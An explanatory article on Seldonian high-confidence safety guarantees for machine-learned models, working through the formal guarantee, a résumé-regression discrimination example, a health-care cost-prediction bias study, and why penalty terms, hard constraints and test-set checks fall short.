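# High-confidence safety guarantees for machine-learned models

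## What a high-confidence guarantee says

A high-confidence safety guarantee is a statement about a procedure that learns models from data: with at least a stated probability, the model it returns will keep within a limit on some harmful behaviour. The user chooses both the limit and the probability before training starts. According to *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst website by researchers who developed such guarantees, learned models already influence decisions such as who receives a loan, who gets a job, how long people spend in prison and which treatment intensive-care patients receive. A model can do well on average at such a task and still seriously harm some of the people it affects. The best-known attempt to prevent this during training is the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*,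 2019).

### Models, data and the usual goal of training

A hospital might want help telling malignant tumours from benign ones. Its data set consists of past records, each with one tumour's measurements and a label recording what the pathologist found. A model is a rule that uses a tumour's measurements to predict whether it is malignant. The model contains adjustable numbers (a large neural network has millions), and θ stands for one complete setting of them, so each θ specifies one model. The training algorithm takes the data set and returns a θ. People often call both the training algorithm and the model "the algorithm", which is seriously misleading here because the guarantee is about the training algorithm, while the hospital assesses patients using only the resulting model.

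To choose among models, training needs a score. An objective function f gives every θ a number, higher for better models, and Thomas and colleagues describe the standard approach to machine learning as the search for

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ,

where Θ is the set of models the algorithm could return. For the tumour model, f might be the share of verdicts that are right. For a model that predicts a number, such as a student's grade average from entrance exam scores, a common choice is the negative mean squared error, f(θ) = −E[(θ(X) − Y)²]. Here X is a student's scores, Y is the grade average that the student goes on to earn, and E is the average over the whole population of students, including those who have not applied yet.

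Nobody can compute that average, but the algorithm can compute the corresponding average over its m records, −(1/m) Σ (θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and training picks the model for which this estimate is best. Inferring the true f from this estimate usually relies on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each record is a separate random draw from one population and that the people the model is later used on come from the same population. Even then, the estimate is biased in the model's favor, because training selected the model for its fit to those same records. Practitioners therefore measure accuracy on a held-out test set not used in training.

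A held-out accuracy of 99% is a fair estimate of average performance, but it does not guarantee that any specific harm is rare. If 1% of tumours are malignant, a model that labels every tumour benign is right 99% of the time and misses every cancer. A hospital could also measure the miss rate, but that too would be an estimate from one sample, with no stated probability that the true rate is below a given limit.

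### The guarantee

The Seldonian framework takes two further inputs from the user. One is a behavioural constraint g, a number that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably and zero or below when it does not. Thomas and colleagues use the tumour case as an illustration, with a limit of 0.1% on missed cancers. One way to write it is

g(θ) = (share of malignant tumours that model θ labels benign) − 0.001.

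A model that misses 0.08% of cancers has g = −0.0002 and is acceptable, and one that misses 0.3% has g = 0.002 and is not. The other input is δ, the largest failure probability that the user will tolerate. A training algorithm a then has to satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the whole data set, and a(D) is the model trained on it. g(a(D)) is the amount by which that model's true miss rate in the population, which nobody observes directly, exceeds the limit. The formula requires g(a(D)) to be zero or below with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 95% for δ = 0.05.

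D is the only random thing in the formula. It depends on which patients happened to come to the hospital in the years that the records cover. Different patients would have given a different D, and so perhaps a different model and a different value of g, but g and a themselves stay the same. (Many training algorithms also use random numbers, which the *Science* paper's supplement counts as part of D.) The supplement calls the question of what is random "a common point of confusion" and explains the guarantee by imagining many complete data sets drawn from the same source, with a model trained on each. At most roughly 100δ% of those models should behave unacceptably.

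Thomas and colleagues reject the requirement that the chosen model be safe with 95% probability, because a given θ either satisfies g(θ) ≤ 0 or does not. The probability is therefore 1 or 0, and the requirement amounts to "pick a safe model", which doesn't help someone who does not know which models are safe. They also consider admitting only models that the data give strong grounds to believe are safe, but this becomes less reliable as the algorithm searches over more models. If the check on each model errs with probability up to δ, and the algorithm can choose among |Θ| models, the probability of choosing an unsafe one can be as large as min{1, δ|Θ|}, which is one half for δ = 0.05 and ten models.

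So the condition has to cover the whole procedure, search included, and it restricts algorithms, not models. A single unsafe model does not violate it. An algorithm violates it by returning unsafe models for too large a share of the data sets it might have received. Thomas and colleagues write the designer's task accordingly, as a search over algorithms:

arg max f(a), over all a in A, subject to Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

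They call this a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A is the set of algorithms under consideration, and f now scores an algorithm instead of a model. Each of the n constraints has its own δᵢ, and the guarantee applies to each constraint separately. Two constraints at δ = 0.05 can therefore leave up to a 10% chance that the returned model breaks at least one. A user who needs both to hold with 95% probability has to combine them into a single g.

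Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, even if it falls far short of the best possible f. They call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee holds only approximately because it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, for example that a sample average follows a normal distribution exactly.

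### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The tumour example has a limit of 0.1% and, with δ = 0.05, a failure probability of 5%. These are probabilities of two different things going wrong.

The 0.1% limit is on how often a single deployed model misses malignant tumours, measured across patients. If a hospital network uses a model exactly at this limit and sees 20,000 malignant tumours, it should expect to miss about 20 of them. Those misses don't violate the guarantee, because the user accepted that rate when setting the limit.

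The 5% is the share of possible data sets on which training may return a model whose miss rate is above 0.1%. The formula doesn't limit how far above, so on an unlucky draw of data the model might miss 0.11% of cancers or 40% of them. A smaller δ makes it rarer for training to return a model beyond the limit, but it doesn't make a model at the limit any safer for an individual patient.

A Seldonian algorithm may return no model at all, an outcome called No Solution Found, which never counts as a failure. Suppose an algorithm returns nothing for 90 data sets in 100, a safe model for five and an unsafe model for the other five. It satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet half of the models it returns are unsafe. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a user who receives a model cannot read δ as the probability that that model is unsafe.

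The two-layer form is older than the Seldonian work. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, the paper that founded the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, illustrates it with an urn that holds S types of marble in unknown proportions. The aim is to draw, with probability above 99%, a sample whose types account for all but 1% of the marbles. The 1% limits how much of the urn the sample fails to represent, and the 99% requirement allows for an unlucky draw. Valiant shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the share of marbles that may be unrepresented and the allowed probability of failure. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. He uses one parameter for both tolerances to keep the results short, and remarks that two independent ones would be more precise. The Seldonian formula separates them, with the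 limit inside g and δ outside.

Some other methods bound the expected risk, which is an average over both the draw of the data and the cases that the model meets. An average of 0.1% is compatible with an algorithm that returns a perfect model for half of all data sets and a model with a 0.2% miss rate for the other half, so half of its models break the limit. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05 rules out that algorithm, but it allows one whose models miss every cancer on 5% of data sets, which makes the average miss rate at least 5%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which develops an expected-risk method, concludes that neither type of guarantee strictly dominates the other. The high-probability form suits cases where someone will train one model and use it for a long time, because patients who get a bad model don't benefit from the good models that other data sets would have produced.

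### Who has to keep the model safe

Three parties have a stake in the guarantee. The designer, typically a machine-learning researcher, writes the training algorithm. The user applies it to a problem and may be almost anyone. The *Science* paper's supplement mentions a child with a LEGO robot and a businessperson fitting a line in Excel, and in the running example the user is the hospital. The third party is the people affected, here the patients, who usually handle neither the algorithm nor the model.

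Under the standard approach, the user has to prevent harm by finding a set of models or an objective function that happens to exclude it. Thomas and colleagues propose to give the designer that responsibility. UMass Amherst argues that when a system misbehaves, the question should be how designers could have built algorithms that let the user avoid the outcome, not what the user did wrong. Its site takes the frequency of such failures as evidence that a few irresponsible users are not the root cause. That is suggestive at best, since failures would also be frequent if careless use were common. The better argument is that users can't be expected to know which models will cause harm. A doctor can recognise a missed cancer in a record, but neither doctors nor researchers can look at the weights of a neural network and tell which settings will cause missed cancers. In the Seldonian scheme, the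 user has to supply only g and δ, without knowing the value of g for any model. The designer has to make sure in advance that the algorithm will respect any g from a class of definitions that users may enter later.

The user still decides which harm to constrain, how much of it to tolerate and how large δ may be. The user generally cannot set δ to zero, because an algorithm that had to be certain could hardly ever return anything. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) say in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper, that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The patients, whose cancers may be missed, have no say in these choices unless the hospital consults them.

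Both versions of the paper state that the framework does not address the problem of giving machines a notion of morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered. For example, the hospital's guarantee about missed cancers does not limit how many healthy people the model sends for surgery, or prevent it from missing more cancers in women than in men, unless somebody writes a g for each.

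### A short history

In 1984, Valiant called for algorithms that, with high probability and in a feasible number of steps, learn a rule that is wrong in only a small fraction of cases. Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as similar in spirit to those of PAC learning. In control engineering, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) lists PAC-style statistical guarantees among three main categories of guarantee derived from data. The Seldonian work began with decision policies, which are rules for choosing one action after another. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh computed a lower confidence bound on how well a new policy would perform without running it. They then used such bounds in a training algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user picks a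 performance floor and δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Poor performance was the only harm it could guard against. The 2017 preprint replaced poor performance with a g chosen by the user, gave the formula its present form, and demonstrated it with algorithms for regression and for decision policies. *Science*, which had first received the work in November 2016, published it three years later with two more authors and a classification algorithm that handles five definitions of fairness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applied the same inequality to language models, on the assumption that the prompts a model receives in use follow the same distribution as those in its training.

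## How an accurate model can treat people unacceptably

A model that classifies every tumour as benign is easy to catch, because anyone who reads a few of its results will notice. Other harms are harder to see. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues construct an example that applies ordinary linear regression to plentiful, correct records. The resulting line predicts about as well as possible from the available information, but its predictions are too low on average for one group of job applicants and too high for the other. The data are synthetic, so the true distribution is known and each suspected cause can be checked against it.

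### The résumé example

An employer wants to predict the aptitude of job applicants from a number x that scores the quality of their résumés. Every applicant belongs to group A or group B, which could be women and men. The employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, each with a résumé score, a group and the aptitude y that the person later showed at work. New résumés don't state the group, so the model has only x to go on. It is a straight line,

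ŷ(x) = θ₁x + θ₂,

and training picks the θ₁ and θ₂ with the smallest squared error on the records.

Thomas and colleagues call the line discriminatory if its predictions are on average too high for one group and too low for the other. Their measure is the discrimination statistic

d(θ) = E[ŷ(X) − Y | A] − E[ŷ(X) − Y | B],

the mean error in group A minus the mean error in group B. A negative value means that the line favours B. Predicting a higher average aptitude for one group doesn't count as discrimination here, since that group may really have a higher average.

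The employer doesn't know how the data are generated, but the designers of the example do. Half of the applicants are in group A and half are in group B. Aptitude is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score is the applicant's aptitude plus noise N, which follows a standard normal distribution in both groups.

From this one can work out the best line by hand. Since X = Y + N, the error of a line is

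θ₁X + θ₂ − Y = θ₂ − (1 − θ₁)Y + θ₁N.

Over all applicants, Y has mean 0 and Y² has mean 2 (1 from the spread within each group, and 1 because each group's mean lies one point from zero). N has mean 0, N² has mean 1, and N is independent of Y. The cross terms therefore average to zero, and the mean squared error is

MSE(θ) = 2(1 − θ₁)² + θ₁² + θ₂².

The best θ₂ is 0. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is −4(1 − θ₁) + 2θ₁, which is zero at θ₁ = 2/3. So the best line is ŷ = 2x/3, with a mean squared error of 2/3.

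Applicants in group A have an average score of 1, so their average prediction is 2/3. Their average aptitude is 1, so their mean error is −1/3. In group B, the average prediction is −2/3 and the average aptitude is −1, so the mean error is +1/3. The gap between the two mean errors is d = −1/3 − 1/3 = −0.67, which is large when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3.

To see what an actual employer would get, Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants, fitted a least-squares line to each and computed its true d. The mean was −0.67. The result would vary little between employers, because with 1,000 applicants the slope has a standard error of roughly 0.015, which puts d between about −0.73 and −0.61 for about 95% of training sets.

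Noise in the résumés explains the direction of the error. A very high score usually reflects some luck as well as aptitude, so the line with the smallest squared error moves every prediction a third of the way towards zero, the average of all applicants. This improves overall accuracy, but it lowers the predictions for group A, where most people have aptitudes above zero, and raises them for group B, where most have aptitudes below it. If résumés measured aptitude without noise, the best slope would be 1 and there would be no gap.

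### Suspected causes that do not explain the gap

Such a gap does not come from flaws in the data, which an employer would probably suspect first. When one group is scarce in the records, training tends to favour models that fit the larger group, but here the groups are equally large. Overstating the aptitude of people in B would also bias the line, but these records contain true aptitudes. Future applicants also come from the same distribution as past ones.

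Perhaps a straight line is too crude. Thomas and colleagues dismiss this with a proof that 2x/3 has the lowest mean squared error of all predictors that use only x, curved ones included. The proof contains a mistake, which is also in Thomas and colleagues' 2017 preprint. It treats the aptitudes of all applicants together as a single normal distribution with variance 2, when they are really a mixture of two normal distributions. For someone known to be in A the best guess is (x + 1)/2, for someone in B it is (x − 1)/2, and an applicant with score x belongs to A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Weighting the two guesses accordingly gives the true optimum,

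ŷ(x) = x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2),

which is slightly curved. Its mean squared error is about 0.662, compared with 0.667 for the line, and its gap is about −0.65. The dismissal therefore stands even though the proof does not: the best predictor of any shape discriminates almost as much as the straight line.

A shortage of data doesn't cause the gap either. With infinitely many applicants, least squares would return exactly 2x/3 and the gap would be −2/3, so more data makes the employer more likely to get a discriminatory line.

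This line discriminates even though it doesn't use the group label, which people often assume is enough to prevent discrimination. In this example, letting the model use the label helps. Separate lines for the two groups, (x + 1)/2 and (x − 1)/2, have a mean error of zero in each group, and the mean squared error falls to 0.5. Thomas and colleagues give three conditions for this remedy. First, the employer has to know the group of each new applicant, which résumés are unlikely to reveal. Second, there must be enough data. With a different distribution of applicants and only five people from each group to learn from, separate lines had an average gap of 0.42 over 1,000 trials. Third, the user must care about plain average errors. If large errors weigh more than proportionally, separate lines can be unfair even with infinite data. The separate lines also rate an applicant from B one point below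 an applicant from A with an identical résumé, which many people would call discrimination.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the objective is the cause, because minimising squared error conflicts with making the mean errors equal. For any straight line, d = 2θ₁ − 2, which is zero only when the slope is 1. At that slope the mean squared error is 1, so removing the gap completely raises the squared error by half. However, the conflict exists only among models that use the résumé score alone. The pair of separate lines reduces both the squared error and the gap.

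An applicant with aptitude y receives an average prediction of 2y/3 in either group, so the line is perfectly fair in the sense that it treats equally able people alike. It is still badly biased if fairness means equal mean errors. Definitions of fairness often conflict in this way, and somebody has to decide which one matters for the application.

The same pattern appears in real data and with nonlinear models. Thomas and colleagues used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grade averages with linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). All three notably overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. Nobody knows the true distribution behind those records, so causes can't be ruled out one by one as they were in the résumé example.

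### Equal accuracy, different treatment

The formula for the mean squared error also shows that two equally accurate models can treat people differently. Lines with slopes of 1 and 1/3 both have a mean squared error of exactly 1, so an employer who compared them on a large held-out test set would find no difference in accuracy. But the steeper line has no gap, while the flatter one has a gap of −1.33, twice as large as that of the least-squares line.

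Training would not normally return either of these lines, since both are well short of the optimum. But lines close to the optimum can also differ in their gaps. Slopes of 0.58 and 0.75 each raise the squared error only about 3% above its minimum, and their gaps are −0.84 and −0.50.

Machine-learning researchers call a training problem underspecified when several models do equally well on it but would behave differently in use. In a large neural network, many parameter settings can reach about the same test accuracy, and which one the user gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training. A behavioural constraint helps by rejecting some of these equally accurate models, but it restricts only the behaviour it describes.

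### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong outcome well

A similar choice between plausible models affected which hospital patients received extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial prediction tool that US health systems use to select patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States every year.

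The tool uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It doesn't use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

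The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Someone checking for racial bias in the tool's predictions of cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found very little.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory values and blood pressure readings, which don't depend on how doctors code a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier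 White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The two findings fit together because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, on average $1,801 less per year for the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which more patients took up recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Because of this difference in spending, a model that predicts costs correctly must underestimate how ill Black patients are.

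This fault differs from the one in the résumé example, where the employer's records contained the right outcome, aptitude, and the harm came from minimising squared error. The hospital's tool had roughly equal errors for both groups, but those errors were measured against an outcome that was a poor substitute for the information the programme needed.

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's decision to predict costs reasonable, because the programme exists partly to save money. It was also common. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated the ten most widely used tools, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar models. So the tool would have passed the usual professional check.

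To test how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They trained each model on a random two thirds of their data, without using race as an input, and tested it on the remaining third. One of the outcomes was avoidable costs, meaning costs from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model learned to predict | Share of all costs that came from patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
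|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The researchers consider the models' predictive performance notably similar. That overstates the similarity for total costs, where the model trained on chronic conditions captures about a quarter less than the model trained on costs, a difference an insurer might well care about. Still, all three are defensible ways to find patients who need help, and the share of Black patients they select nearly doubles from one end of the table to the other.

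Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the patients enrolled at each level of the score had been chosen at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If doctors had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### Other systems in use

The health-care study is unusual because the researchers could see how the tool worked. Companies rarely give outsiders that access, so most evidence about deployed systems comes from people who can test only their behavior. Obermeyer and colleagues list several such findings. Women were less likely than men to see online advertisements for highly paid jobs, searches for distinctively Black-sounding names brought up more advertisements for arrest records, and facial recognition systems that police increasingly use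 performed worse on the faces of women and Black people. Such audits can establish that a disparity exists, but without the training data and the objective, researchers can only guess at its cause.

*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) describes how criminal justice data can be distorted. Suppose a developer removes ethnic origin from a model that advises judges on parole but keeps the number of previous offences. If the police have watched one group more closely, that number will be higher for its members even when their conduct was the same. Plea bargaining distorts the data further, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty when they expect a lighter sentence. Kusner and Loftus argue that developers need causal models, which set out how each quantity in the data came about,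 to separate such effects from real differences. They concede that the data alone generally can't identify the right causal model, so the remedy depends on experiments and expert judgement.

### Which of these harms a guarantee could have caught

A high-confidence guarantee can prevent harms like the résumé gap. The employer would set g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε, and for ε = 0.1, lines with slopes between 0.95 and 1.05 are acceptable. A Seldonian algorithm would return a line outside that range for at most a fraction δ of possible training sets. The employer needs to know which group each past applicant belongs to, but not the groups of new applicants. The best acceptable line is less accurate than least squares, with a mean squared error of 0.91 compared with 0.67, and the employer has to judge whether limiting the gap is worth the lost accuracy.

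Face recognition would also suit a guarantee, because error rates by group are easy to define and developers usually know who is in a photograph, so the recorded outcome is reliable. If the data contained too few Black faces to show that the error rate was within the limit, the algorithm would have to return No Solution Found, and the developer would learn of the shortage before anyone used the system. The disparity in job advertisements would also be easy to constrain if the company knew which users were women.

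For the health-care tool, whether a guarantee protects patients depends on which g the user writes. An obvious constraint would require Black and White patients with the same score to have similar costs, say within 5%. The real gap was about 3% at the median and a little over 4% in the top scores, so with enough data an algorithm could have certified the tool. The guarantee would have been valid, but it would have made a harmful product look safe. A constraint on the difference in chronic conditions at the enrolment threshold would have caught the problem. The data were available, since the tool already used diagnoses as inputs and the hospital recorded race. But somebody would first have had to suspect, without help from the guarantee, that Black and White patients with similar costs might differ in health.

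Even the better constraint relies on imperfect records, because a chronic condition appears in the data only after a doctor has diagnosed it. In the study, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.31 compared with 4.94), although they had more recorded illnesses. Some of their conditions may have gone undiagnosed. If so, the true gap in health would be larger than the measured one, and a model could pass the test while actually breaking the limit.

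In the parole example, arrests may be the only recorded evidence of reoffending. A constraint on equal error rates would then apply to errors in predicting arrests, and a model could satisfy it while overstating the danger posed by people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Lowering δ or collecting more records of the same kind would not help, since both only make the guarantee about arrests more certain.

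When the records contain several candidate outcomes, it may be possible to detect a bad one before training the final model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on health-care claims with the three outcomes from the table above. It reports that the method can pick out the outcome that minimises this kind of bias from a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and amounting to 3% of the available data. This would have been useful to the hospital, which had diagnoses on file, but a parole board with only arrest records would have no other outcome to compare them with.

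## Why penalties, hard constraints and good test results are not guarantees

Suppose the employer in the résumé example has decided that the gap |d| between the two groups' mean errors must not exceed ε = 0.1. Practitioners had several ways to limit a known harm like this long before the Seldonian framework. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues argue that each one either provides no guarantee or requires knowledge that the user doesn't have.

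### Penalty terms

The most common remedy is to make the harm count against a model's score. The employer subtracts a penalty, also called a soft constraint, from the objective:

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|.

The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much accuracy training should give up for a smaller gap. At λ = 0, training returns the least-squares line, with its gap of 0.67. If λ is very large, training removes the gap however much accuracy is lost.

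To find the weight λ that matches ε = 0.1, Thomas and colleagues simulated 1,000 training sets for a range of weights. The smallest weight that brought the average gap down to 0.1 was about 4.9. An employer could not have found this value, because the simulations used far more data than an employer would have. Guessing is risky because half this weight leaves an average gap well above 0.1 and twice this weight makes the squared error unnecessarily large, as Thomas and colleagues point out in their 2017 preprint. Even the right weight does not guarantee a gap within the limit, since an average gap of 0.1 means that roughly half of the training sets produce a line whose gap exceeds 0.1.

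The value of 4.9 doesn't actually follow from the formula above. For slopes between 2/3 and 1, the penalised error is

2(1 − θ₁)² + θ₁² + 2λ(1 − θ₁),

which is smallest when 1 − θ₁ = (1 − λ)/3. The gap is then 2(1 − λ)/3, so with unlimited data a weight of 0.85 would bring it to 0.1, and a weight of 1 would remove it. If the penalty were λd² instead, the gap would be 2/(3 + 4λ), which is 0.1 at λ = 4.25. This is much closer to the published value, so the simulation may have used a squared penalty. Either way, the same limit can correspond to very different weights depending on a detail of the penalty.

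The right weight also depends on the applicants. If the noise in the résumé scores had twice the variance, the employer would need λ = 1.8 to bring the gap to 0.1. Keeping λ at 0.85 would give a gap of 0.58, nearly six times the limit. The limit would not change. It is a number of aptitude points, and an employer can consider, without analysing any data, how many points of bias are tolerable. By contrast, λ sets how heavily bias counts relative to squared error, and the employer doesn't know in advance how much a smaller gap will increase the squared error. This is the main reason Thomas and colleagues let the user choose ε rather than λ. *Conformal Policy Control* likewise lets users state the risk they tolerate instead of tuning weights.

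Multi-objective methods treat accuracy and fairness as two goals and compute the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither can be improved without worsening the other. In the résumé example, the frontier consists of the lines through the origin with slopes from 2/3 to 1. The employer still has to pick one of these lines, which amounts to choosing λ. The employer could pick the line whose gap is 0.1, but when the frontier is computed from records, each line's gap is only an estimate.

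### Tuning the weight in large models

Engineers often choose the penalty weight λ by training a model, measuring the result, adjusting λ and training again. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a neural network at least half of whose parameters had to be zero. It took seven complete training runs to find a value of λ that met this requirement to within one percentage point. That value may not suit another network or task, and with several constraints, engineers have to tune all the penalty weights together.

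For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalty method instead minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. This function is concave on the interval for every non-negative c, so its minimum is always at one of the ends and never at π/6. With c below 1, the method returns x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With c above 1, it returns x = 0, which meets the limit but raises cos x to 1.

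In the résumé example, each limit has a matching weight because the squared error and the gap are both convex functions of the line's parameters. Training a neural network is generally not a convex problem, so some limits may have no matching weight. Engineers also can't easily check whether their limit has one, since they would have to solve the constrained problem first.

Making the weight very large is not a good solution either. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that a squared penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, which makes training unstable and slow. Likewise, 2/(3 + 4λ) never reaches zero for any finite λ.

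Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the penalty weight during training. The simplest version raises the weight while the model breaks the limit on the training data and lowers it when the model has room to spare. They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The adaptive method reached the target across a broad range of settings, while none of the fixed weights they tried did. As in the Seldonian framework, the user states a limit, but Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on the training data and break it on new data.

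This can happen often even in a simple problem. Suppose the employer chooses a λ large enough that training completely removes the gap in the records. With 1,000 applicants, the line's true gap still varies across training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and it exceeds 0.1 for about 11% of them. With 100 applicants, it exceeds 0.1 for about 60%. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, regression with a penalty always returned a line, and with little data that line often broke the limit, even when λ was large.

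### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes unacceptable models from the set Θ before training starts, so that the algorithm can't return them. The employer would replace Θ with the safe set

S = {θ : |d(θ)| ≤ 0.1}.

In the résumé example, S contains the lines with slopes from 0.95 to 1.05. But this range depends on the average scores and aptitudes of the two groups, which the designers of the example know and the employer doesn't. If résumés understate the aptitude of people in group A by half a point on average, the gap is d = 1.5θ₁ − 2, and the safe slopes run from about 1.27 to 1.40. An employer who restricted training to slopes between 0.95 and 1.05 would then exclude every safe line.

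Hard constraints work well when someone can check them without knowing the population. A clinic can cap the insulin dose a model can recommend, because the cap applies to the model's output, not its effects on patients. Control engineers can design controllers that keep a machine out of states they have marked as unsafe, if they know enough about how the machine moves. Thomas and colleagues mention earlier training algorithms, one by Thomas himself, that return only policies from a safe set but assume the user already has that set. Other researchers have tried to derive constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, but their methods offer no practical guarantee that the constraints are right.

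### Chance constraints and robust methods

Often no model can avoid a harm with certainty. Chance constraints, which operations researchers have used since 1959, therefore limit its probability:

Pr( g(θ, W) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Engineers have applied chance constraints to reservoirs, call-centre staffing and power grids with uncertain wind. The formula looks like the Seldonian one, but the random quantity is W, the circumstances in which a given model will be used, rather than D, the data used to train it. For the tumour model, W could be the next malignant tumour, and the constraint could require the model to recognise it with a probability of at least 99.9%, which is equivalent to the 0.1% limit on missed cancers. The constraint does not limit how often training returns a model that misses more than that.

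A chance constraint defines a safe set, but the user normally has to know the distribution of W to work out which models belong to it. Some variants need less information. One requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in a known set, and another uses samples from the distribution. However, these variants tend to assume that the objective and the set of allowed models are convex, and that the random quantities follow particular kinds of distribution. Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle the résumé example.

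Robust optimisation looks for a model that works reasonably well in every environment on a list. The user must be able to name a small set of environments that very probably includes the real one. Suppose the employer suspects that résumés understate the aptitude of group A but doesn't know by how much. If the amount is certainly below 0.1 points, a slope of 1.02 keeps the gap within the limit in every case, but if it could be anything from zero to half a point, no slope can do so. An employer who narrows the range without good evidence can find a slope, but it may be unsafe in the real environment. If the robust method includes the harm as a penalty, someone also still has to choose λ.

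Related risk-sensitive methods penalise models whose results vary widely, or score each model by its average performance in the worst cases. They usually require less knowledge of the problem, but they don't let users define harm however they want, and they typically offer no practical guarantee.

Data-driven robust optimisation is an exception. It constructs the set of environments from the data, and Thomas and colleagues count its algorithms as Seldonian because they satisfy constraints with high probability. These algorithms are fast, but at the time of the *Science* paper they could handle only convex constraints and certain objectives, so they could not be used for any of that paper's applications.

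### Passing a test by luck

Training a model in any convenient way and accepting it if its measured harm on a test set is below the limit does not guarantee safety, because the true harm can still be above the limit. Suppose that a tumour model misses 0.3% of cancers, three times the limit, and the hospital tests it on 1,000 malignant tumours. The hospital should expect three misses, but there is about a 20% chance that it will see one or none, which would put the measured rate within the limit.

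The hospital could demand that the model make no mistakes at all on the 1,000 tumours. The same model would pass this stricter test about 5% of the time, which may be an acceptable risk for a single model. Now suppose that the hospital has 100 such models, all unsafe, and tests each on a separate set of 1,000 tumours, so that the results are independent. The probability that at least one passes is

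1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

On average, five of them pass. If the hospital also has a safe model that is slightly less accurate overall, and always picks the most accurate model that passes, it will choose an unsafe one 99.4% of the time. Each test is as reliable as before, but the hospital is choosing from the models that passed, which include unsafe ones that passed by chance.

If the hospital used the same tumours for all 100 models, models with similar weaknesses would tend to pass or fail together, and the probability would usually be lower. For 100 identical models it would be 5%. But training algorithms search through far more than 100 models. A penalty computed on the training data also steers the search towards models with little measured harm, including some whose measured harm is low only by luck. For the same reason, a held-out test set loses its value if the hospital keeps retraining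 and retesting on it until a model passes.

### Constraining the belief that a model is safe

Lucky models are also the reason why Thomas and colleagues reject a constraint on the belief that a model is safe:

arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ, subject to B(θ ∈ S | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

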